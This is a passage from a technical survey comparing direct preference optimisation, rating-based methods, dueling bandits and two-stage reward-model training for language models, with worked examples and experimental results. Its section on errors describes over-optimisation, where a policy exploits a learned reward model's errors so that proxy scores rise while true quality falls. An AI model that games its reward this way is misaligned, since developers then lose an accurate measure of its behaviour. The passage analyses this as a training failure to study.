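shortfall ≤ constant × √( C · min{ e^(Rmax) Rmax², Rmax² + V } · log(|Π|/δ) / N )

where the constant also hides logarithmic factors. Here the error from the ratings keeps falling as N grows, because the theorem keeps the method's assumption that ratings are correct on average, with noise of variance V. It therefore tolerates random noise but no systematic error. Reversing 10% of the ratings would shrink the average rating gap by a fifth, which violates the assumption. RDPO's theorem covers such errors.

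For Rmax = 5 and V = 1, Rmax² + V is 26, compared with 3,710 for the term that uses only labels. The bound takes the square root of these terms, so ratings improve it by a factor of 12. Compared with the DPO guarantee, which has e^(4Rmax) in place of e^(Rmax), the improvement would be a factor of about 22,000. The paper calls both improvements exponential despite this difference. Under the ML-RDPO bound, ratings would still help if their noise had a standard deviation of 60, even though the true rewards range only from 0 to 5. In the table above, however, a standard deviation of 2 already makes a rating gap no more informative than a label for a near-tie.

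These theorems compare upper bounds, so they don't prove that DPO must be as slow as its bound allows. Viano and colleagues cite a conjecture that the exponential dependence is unavoidable when a learner has only a fixed set of labels. They also cite a method that confines the dependence to less important terms by generating new responses during training.

Their proof technique also gives a guarantee for Distilled DPO, which uses only ratings, with the same Rmax² + V. Accurate ratings therefore remove the exponential factor without any preference labels, and the labels in ML-RDPO protect against noisy ratings. Neither signal improves C, because rating the responses already in the dataset doesn't add the responses it lacks. An extra penalty on the policy can replace C with a smaller number that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, but the researchers found that this penalty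 can make training numerically unstable.

### Paying only for the cheaper signal

Combining rewards and comparisons can work better than using either alone when rewards are better for judging some options and comparisons are better for judging others. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a multi-armed bandit, a learning problem with a fixed list of options and no changing state. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one option and observes its reward (0 or 1). It also picks a pair of options and observes which one wins a comparison. Rewards and comparisons must rank the options in the same order, but they don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

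The aim is to minimise regret, the total cost of picking inferior options. Testing an option costs its reward gap, which is the best option's average reward minus its own. Its comparison gap is the best option's win rate against it minus 50%, and a comparison costs the average of the two options' comparison gaps. Total regret gives reward costs a weight w and comparison costs a weight 1 − w. (The paper writes α for w.)

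Any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem of this kind has to gather enough evidence against each inferior option k. For large T, this means

n_k · kl(μ_k, μ₁) + Σⱼ m_kj · kl(p_kj, ½) ≥ log T

where n_k is the number of rewards observed from option k, and m_kj is the number of comparisons between k and a better option j. The average rewards of k and the best option are μ_k and μ₁, and p_kj is the probability that k beats j. The function kl is the KL divergence between two coin flips with the given probabilities.

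Evidence from the two sources adds up, and so do their costs. The cheapest plan is therefore to get all the evidence against an option from whichever source costs less per unit of evidence. If the best option is also the most informative opponent, regret must be at least proportional to

log T · Σₖ min{ w / reward gap of k, (1 − w) / comparison gap of k }

Suppose a developer is choosing among three code models. Model A passes the tests 90% of the time, B 85% and C 30%. Users prefer A's programs to B's 70% of the time and to C's 75%. The table gives the approximate amount of evidence needed to rule out B and C over 100,000 rounds, and the resulting regret, with w = 0.5.

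| Model to rule out | Using tests | Using comparisons with A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 941 tests, regret 23.5 | 140 comparisons, regret 7.0 |
| C | 11 tests, regret 3.3 | 88 comparisons, regret 5.5 |

Ruling out both models with tests costs about 27, and doing it with comparisons costs 12.5. Using comparisons for B and tests for C costs 10.3. Two separate learners that never shared their conclusions would each have to rule out both models, for a total of about 39. In this example, most of the benefit comes from sharing conclusions, and choosing the best source for each model adds a smaller saving. (The published theorem omits a factor of ½ from the cost of a comparison. Leaving it out would double the comparison costs here but wouldn't change which source is cheaper for either model.)

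### Two algorithms for sharing evidence

ElimFusion, one of two algorithms that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps a single list of options and tests and compares them evenly. It removes an option as soon as either source shows with high confidence that another is better. The algorithm is simple, but it keeps collecting both kinds of evidence until one is conclusive. It also spreads comparisons over every pair, which multiplies the comparison part of the regret bound by the number of options.

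DecoFusion separates exploration from exploitation. In each round it picks an option that still needs investigation and decides at random whether to investigate it with a test or a comparison. It uses the other kind of feedback on the option that currently looks best. The probability of investigating by comparison is w² / (w² + (1 − w)²), which is 94% when w = 0.8. The algorithm stops investigating an option once either source has provided enough evidence.

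The algorithm doesn't need to know in advance which source adds less regret for each option. In the example, its regret would be about 14.5 by the same approximations, compared with the minimum of 10.3, because half of its investigations use the source that adds more regret. Its regret matches the simplified lower bound up to a constant. If w is 0 or 1, one kind of feedback adds no regret, so the algorithm explores only with that kind and its regret no longer grows with T.

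The main simulation had 16 options, 200,000 rounds and 100 repetitions, with w = 0.5. ElimFusion's regret was about 41 times DecoFusion's, but both algorithms combine the two signals, so this difference reflects their design more than the value of a second signal. ElimFusion also outperformed a version that kept separate lists for rewards and comparisons by 81.3%, which is a fairer measure of that value. DecoFusion did better than two separate algorithms, each optimal for one kind of feedback.

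In these experiments, both kinds of simulated feedback ranked the options identically. The options were also independent, so learning about one revealed nothing about the others. A language model has far too many possible responses to test each one separately, so the size of the savings may not carry over.

### When the sources disagree

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, allow the sources to depart from a shared standard. The learner receives preference labels but no numeric rewards. In each of T episodes, it produces one trajectory with its own policy and another with a fixed reference policy, and each of M sources labels the pair. An ideal annotator would prefer the learner's trajectory with a certain probability, and each source's probability may differ from it. For every source, these differences add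 up to at most D over all episodes. (The paper writes K for T and ω for D.) Regret is the total shortfall in the learner's win rate against the reference policy, as the ideal annotator would judge it.

No algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of max{ √(T/M), D }. The paper's algorithm achieves √(T/M) + D when the environment's transitions are known, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the preferences. With T = 10,000 episodes, going from M = 4 sources to 16 cuts √(T/M) from 50 to 25. But if each source's probabilities are off by an average of one percentage point, D is 100, and adding sources can't reduce it. When the transitions are unknown, learning them adds another term, which extra sources also can't reduce because they all label the same trajectories.

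The dependence on D is unavoidable because small errors in the labels can hide a small difference between policies. Suppose one policy would beat the reference policy in 51% of the ideal annotator's comparisons, and another in 50%. If every source answers at random, each label's probability is off by at most one percentage point, but no algorithm can tell which policy is better. Over 10,000 episodes, a learner that picks between them at random gets about 50 fewer wins on average than one that always uses the better policy.

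In some cases, pooling all the labels as if they were unbiased is far worse, with regret on the order of min{ D√T, T }. For D = 10 and T = 10,000, this is about 1,000, compared with 60 for the paper's algorithm with four sources. The algorithm avoids this problem by giving less weight to comparisons it was still very uncertain about. It needs an upper limit on D to set these weights, and its guarantee may fail if the true D is higher.

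All of this assumes one ideal annotator. If two groups of users want different things, their differences don't average out. A constant difference of five percentage points from the chosen ideal makes D equal to 500 after 10,000 episodes and 5,000 after 100,000, so the guaranteed bound on regret per episode never falls. Regret is also undefined until the developer decides whose preferences count as ideal. Shi and colleagues leave multiple objectives to future work and suggest measuring performance for each group or in the worst case.

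The theories of ratings and labels have the same limitation. RDPO's guarantee defines the true gap as the one underlying the annotators' labels, so if tests measure something users don't care about, it counts as an error in the ratings. As labels accumulate, the prescribed β₁ grows and the tests lose their influence, even if the developer included them to protect correctness.

ElimFusion would resolve such a conflict arbitrarily. Suppose program A passes 90% of its tests and B passes 85%, but users prefer B 70% of the time. The users' votes would remove A long before the tests could remove B, because a 70% win rate takes far fewer observations to establish than a difference of five percentage points. The developer can't prevent this by giving the tests more weight, because the elimination rule doesn't use w.

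## Comparison with two-stage reward-model training

Statistical guarantees don't show whether direct training works better than fitting a reward model first. Khorasani and colleagues compared the two approaches in GridWorld, a small simulated game, where their DFA method learned only from comparisons of whole trajectories.

### The GridWorld experiment

The game uses a 5-by-5 grid. About half of the cells hold a random reward that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The agent starts in the centre and moves up, down, left or right for 20 steps. The game reverses each move with probability 0.4, so "up" becomes "down". Simulated annotators compare the returns of two trajectories and vote under the Bradley-Terry model with κ = 1. The majority of 500 votes becomes the label.

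DFA had these competitors:

- A reward model followed by PPO, in two versions. One used 200,000 environment steps to train the reward model and the other used 400,000.
- ZPG, an earlier method from Zhang and Ying that estimates the policy's gradient from preferences without a reward model.
- OnlineDPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh samples from the policy.
- PPO on the true reward, which serves as an upper bound because the other methods can't see that reward.

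DFA learned faster than both reward-model versions, reached higher rewards, and came close to PPO on the true reward. The paper shows these results only in graphs, with 90% confidence intervals from five random seeds, and its text doesn't describe OnlineDPO's results. The official code for ZPG wasn't available, so Khorasani and colleagues wrote their own version and reported the best performance they could get from it.

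They report the same pattern on a 10 by 10 grid with 500 votes per label, and on a 20 by 20 grid with 100 votes or one vote per label. The larger grids were not much harder if episodes still lasted 20 steps, because an agent that always chooses the same direction ends up only four cells from the centre on average and rarely sees most of a 20 by 20 grid. The single-vote run is a better test, because one annotator picks the worse trajectory 27% of the time when the returns differ by 1.

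Each label is the majority of 500 votes, so the labels contain almost no noise. When two returns differ by only 0.2, a single annotator picks the better trajectory 55% of the time, but the majority picks it about 99% of the time. The policy and the reward model are also tables, with one number for each of the four actions in each cell. Neither has to generalise to unseen situations, which is the main difficulty for a language model.

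DFA also seems to have received more labels than the reward model. The reward model's settings list 5,000 pairs of trajectories, which account for the 200,000 steps at 20 steps per trajectory. DFA's settings list 100,000 iterations with one pair in each. If every iteration used a new pair, a full run of DFA used 20 times as many labels as the smaller reward model and 10 times as many as the larger one. DFA's pairs also came from its current policy, while the reward model's pairs were collected before PPO began. The paper doesn't report how accurately the reward model ranked new trajectories, so the problem could be in the reward model or in PPO. The experiment shows that DFA can learn from comparisons in a game with a lot of chance, but not that it would beat two-stage training on the same labels.

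### Why the best scale was so small

DFA was very sensitive to β. It learned almost nothing at β = 1, did better between 0.2 and 0.6, and did best at 0.001. It got worse again at 10⁻⁸, which Khorasani and colleagues attribute to an "overly stochastic" policy. But according to their own theorem, the policy that minimises the loss becomes less random as β shrinks.

The size of the gradient is a better explanation. Each label's gradient with respect to the log-probabilities is at most β, so it is tiny when β is 10⁻⁸. The Adam optimiser normally compensates for small gradients by dividing by their typical size. But it adds a small constant to the divisor, usually 10⁻⁸, so it doesn't compensate fully when the gradients are that small. A policy that started out random would then still be fairly random when training stopped, because it hadn't finished learning. Longer training should fix this.

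The failure at β = 1 probably comes from luck. Suppose reversed moves decide most of the outcome, so that a trajectory with the better of two moves wins only 55% of comparisons against one with the worse move. To predict that 55% win rate, the policy needs a log-probability gap of 0.2/β between the two moves. With β = 1 it takes the better move 55% of the time, and with β = 0.001 it takes it practically always.

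A very small β also gives every label nearly the same weight in the update. At β = 0.001, the policy's predictions stay close to 50% unless two log-probabilities differ by hundreds. DFA drew both trajectories from its current policy, which makes the update almost identical to REINFORCE with a reward for winning a comparison and an equal penalty for losing. Over many samples, luck averages out and the policy learns to win often. This doesn't always maximize average return, since the risky action in the earlier gamble won more often but lost on average. In GridWorld, a trajectory collects many small rewards, so a policy that wins more often usually earns a higher average return too.

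### What each network can represent

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare two-stage training with DPO, assuming unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. Both methods reach the optimal policy if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the optimal policy. They can differ when one of the networks is too limited.

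For example, suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 4, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. Suppose also that the network can't distinguish A from C, so it has to give them the same reward if it is a reward model, or the same probability if it is a policy. The table shows how often each method's policy produces A, B and C.

| Reward model | Policy | Two-stage training | DPO |
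|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 94%, 5%, 2% | 94%, 5%, 2% |
| Full | Limited | 42%, 16%, 42% | 38%, 24%, 38% |
| Limited | Full | 38%, 24%, 38% | 94%, 5%, 2% |
| Limited | Limited | 38%, 24%, 38% | 38%, 24%, 38% |

In the second row, the reward model learns that A and C are worth 2 on average, 1 more than B, and reinforcement learning finds the best available policy. DPO instead fits the average of two win rates, 95% for A over B and 27% for C over B. The logistic function flattens for large gaps, so this average understates how good A is. In the third row, the reward model has the same error, and DPO avoids it by not using a reward model.

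Shi and colleagues prove that the pattern in the first three rows holds in general. Two-stage training does at least as well as DPO if only the policy is limited, and DPO does at least as well if only the reward model is. The methods tie if both networks have the same limits, and either can do better if the limits differ. Giving DPO true labels on fresh responses doesn't bring it level with two-stage training when only the policy is limited, but when both networks have the same limits, this version in some cases beats both two-stage training and standard DPO.

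In language models, the policy is more likely to be limited than the reward model, because it has to choose each token in light of everything that could follow, while the reward model only has to judge the finished response. Reward models can therefore be much smaller. Shi and colleagues cite a well-known system that used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

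The policy's harder task can also require more labels. Shi and colleagues construct an example in which the model writes two tokens, and only k of the d features of the first token affect the reward. With n labels, the squared error of DPO's implicit reward is at best proportional to d/n, while a reward model can reach about (k log d)/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, (k log d)/n is about 14 times smaller than d/n. DPO can't exploit the small number of relevant features, because the value of the first token also depends on what may follow, and that dependence involves all d features.

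To achieve this advantage, the reward model has to find the best set of k features, which is generally too slow to compute. The practical alternative only guarantees an error of about √((k log d)/n), and the lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least on the order of d². With a million labels in the example, and ignoring constants, the practical guarantee is 0.008 and DPO's is 0.001. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a reward model that is practical to train would need fewer labels than DPO.

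Shi and colleagues' experiments support the general idea, though on a small scale. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 labelled pairs. As the number of pairs fell, a separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward. In other tests, two-stage training performed better when they froze half of the policy's layers, while DPO with fresh labels performed better when they instead froze most of the reward model.

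### Controlled comparisons on language models

Early studies disagreed about whether PPO or DPO was better, and Shi and colleagues link the disagreement to the quality of the reward models. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO could beat PPO when PPO used a fairly weak reward model. In 2024, two other groups found that PPO could beat DPO when PPO used a good reward model or a perfect reward signal. Those studies changed both the training algorithm and the source of the feedback.

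Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, removed that difference. They trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings for both methods. For the direct method, they trained the policy on the human labels. For the two-stage method, they first fitted a reward model to those labels, starting from the same checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries for each post and trained the policy on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries.

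With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than direct DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same when both methods had less data. A poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers tuned direct DPO extensively and got better results from it than earlier work had. The reward model could also improve a policy already trained with DPO on the same labels.

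This is surprising because new samples contain no new information about what people want. The reward model scores them using only what it learned from the original labels. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards. They then tested several explanations for the gap:

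- More training examples don't explain it. Adding new posts almost tripled the data for the two-stage method but barely changed its win rate.
- The KL restraint doesn't explain it either, because both methods used the same one.
- The reward model did generalise better. It predicted held-out labels more accurately than a policy's log-probabilities did, and adding a reference policy, as in DPO, lowered accuracy further. The ranking was the same when each model had to pick the best of many new summaries.

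Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging a summary is easier than writing one. Two-stage training first finds a fairly simple reward that fits the labels. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while direct training has to search all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

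They also predicted that the two-stage method's advantage would disappear on tasks where judging is no easier than writing. The advantage shrank to about one percentage point for two-word summaries. It vanished when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary. To judge by that score, a reward model would have to memorise the reference summaries, and a model that had memorised them could write them out. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a reward that is hard to learn also produces an inaccurate reward model, which would remove the advantage whether or not writing was equally hard.

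*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies how the two kinds of reward model change during training. Shi and colleagues say it likewise shows that DPO is not an ideal way to estimate rewards.

Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA got much worse results from two-stage training. They used a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the "true" judge to label the training pairs and score the final models. Direct methods used 120,000 labelled prompts. Online methods used fresh responses, scored by either the true judge or a new reward model trained on the labelled pairs. The table gives win rates against the starting model on prompts similar to those in training. RPO here is the version with the KL loss and four responses per prompt.

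| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on labelled pairs | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO on a fixed dataset | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Online RPO with the true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online RPO with a learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

Scoring fresh responses helped when the scores were accurate. With the learned reward model, the 70B policy barely improved during training, and a different online algorithm gave almost the same result (52.6%). The learned model's scores kept rising during training while the true judge's scores fell. The 70B figures come from single runs, but the difference of 29 percentage points between DPO and training with the learned reward model is far too large to be explained by sampling error on 1,024 prompts.

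Several differences could explain why Swamy and colleagues found an advantage where Sun and colleagues found a large disadvantage. Swamy and colleagues sampled summaries from a fixed policy and trained on them, which limits how far the trained policy can exploit the reward model's errors. Sun and colleagues sampled new responses throughout training. They also did not try to find the best way to train a reward model and left that to future work.

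Where the labelled pairs come from may also matter. In NVIDIA's experiment, the pairs came from the starting model, so DPO already trained on the kind of response the model would give. The human labels in the summarisation experiment covered summaries from many models. When Swamy and colleagues replaced them with GPT-4o's labels on pairs from the starting model, two-stage training from that model did only about as well as DPO. Some of two-stage training's original advantage may therefore come from replacing old responses with the policy's own.

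Sun and colleagues recommend online training when an accurate judge is available, such as a program that checks answers. The 70B model's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts reached 93.8% after three rounds of training with the true judge. For developers who rely on human labels, they recommend repeated rounds of direct training, with new labels on the latest model's responses each time. Its results also improved with every round, and the gap to online training narrowed.

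### Errors, costs and inspection

The falling scores in NVIDIA's experiment are an example of over-optimisation. Suppose a reward model scores 25 responses whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and its errors have the same standard deviation. On average, the highest-scoring response will be 1.4 better than a typical one, compared with 2.0 if the scores were exact. If the errors are three times as large, the improvement drops to 0.6, because the top score now mostly reflects a lucky error. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection thousands of times and can move the policy towards kinds of responses the labels never covered, where the errors may be largest.

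DPO avoids this risk because it doesn't score new responses during training. However, its loss can still favour responses outside the dataset without any evidence that they are good. Both methods therefore make mistakes on unfamiliar responses, but a separate reward model lets the developer look for them before they affect the policy. The developer can check the reward model against held-out labels, read the responses it scores highest, and retrain it.

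A reward model is also reusable. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, describe it as an evaluator that can score any number of candidate responses. Their method gives each candidate a target probability proportional to its current probability times an exponential of its score, then trains the policy to match these targets. If two candidates are equally likely and one scores 1 higher, the targets could be 73% and 27%. In a test with Pythia-410M, the resulting policy matched 56.0% of held-out labels, compared with 52.4% for DPO. Both figures are close to chance, and DDO-RM had a reward model that DPO lacked. Zhang and colleagues call the result preliminary and say that PPO with the same reward model would be a fairer comparison.

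A developer can also score answers with a DPO policy's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues found that using these scores to pick the best of several samples could improve the policy's answers, although using a separate reward model gave better ones. The implicit reward also changes whenever the policy does, so it can't serve as a fixed standard.

Using a reward model takes extra memory and computation. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. PPO usually keeps four such models in memory (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic), or 56 gigabytes, not counting gradients and other data stored for training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy, or 28 gigabytes. A smaller reward model narrows the difference, and algorithms such as GRPO don't use a critic. But every online method has to generate responses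 during training, which is slow, while DPO trains on existing responses.

### Using both signals in a two-stage pipeline

Combining ratings and preference labels doesn't require direct training. A developer can fit a single reward model r_φ to both, by adding a squared error for the ratings to the usual loss for the labels:

L(φ) = average of ( r_φ(x, y) − rating )² / (2V) − average of log σ( κ [ r_φ(winner) − r_φ(loser) ] )

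V is again the variance of the noise in the ratings. The ratings set the reward's level and scale, which preference labels don't determine. The labels add precision on near-ties, where raters often give both responses the same score. ML-RDPO applies the same two kinds of error to the policy's implicit reward, but it can use only the difference between two ratings. A reward model can also learn from single ratings, and it avoids UNA's problem because its outputs don't have to form probabilities that sum to one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) provides data for this kind of training by adding preference labels to ratings.

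Another option is to train the reward model and the policy together. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, argue that training in separate stages wastes data. If there are few good preference labels, the reward model will be inaccurate, and the policy will learn its errors even when the developer also has plenty of demonstrations (examples of good responses). Their method trains the reward model so that it fits the preference labels and its optimal policy fits the demonstrations. With zero weight on the demonstrations, the method reduces to the ordinary two-stage pipeline. Li and colleagues report large improvements over existing methods on language models and simulated robots, especially when one kind of data is scarce or poor, but warn that joint training may need much more computation.

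A developer can also write part of the reward by hand and learn the rest. *CoRe* (2026) applies this idea to robots that handle objects, without using human labels. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, writes a formal reward from knowledge of the task and revises it during training. A vision-language model also compares videos of the robot's behaviour, and the resulting labels train a residual reward for whatever the formal reward misses.

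The researchers tested *CoRe* on ten simulated tasks and five real ones. In one task, the robot had to grasp, position and align a peg to insert it into a hole, and rewarding only success was ineffective. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns its reward from a vision-language model's preferences, succeeded 14.7% of the time, while *CoRe* succeeded almost every time. Reward design alone led to faster learning on this task but a lower final success rate. When opening a drawer, most methods succeeded every time, so a second source of reward could not raise their success rate. On straightening a rope, *CoRe* did better than a human-written reward.

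These results are good evidence that a designed reward can make up for weak preference labels. They are less informative about how much the learned part adds, because RL-VLM-F, unlike *CoRe*, has no designed reward and compares still images instead of videos.

In the code assistant, the designed part could be the test score f and the learned part a correction c, fitted to users' votes with

P(A ≻ B) = σ( [ f(A) + c(A) ] − [ f(B) + c(B) ] )

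The votes are then used only to learn what the tests leave out, so unlike RDPO, the method doesn't count the same evidence twice. But the correction can also cancel out the test results. In the earlier example, A passes the tests (f = 1), B fails them (f = 0), and 73% of users prefer B. To match the votes, B's total reward must be 1 higher than A's, so with enough votes the correction favours B by 2 and the test result no longer matters. Unless the developer limits the size of the correction, the tests influence the reward only where votes are scarce.
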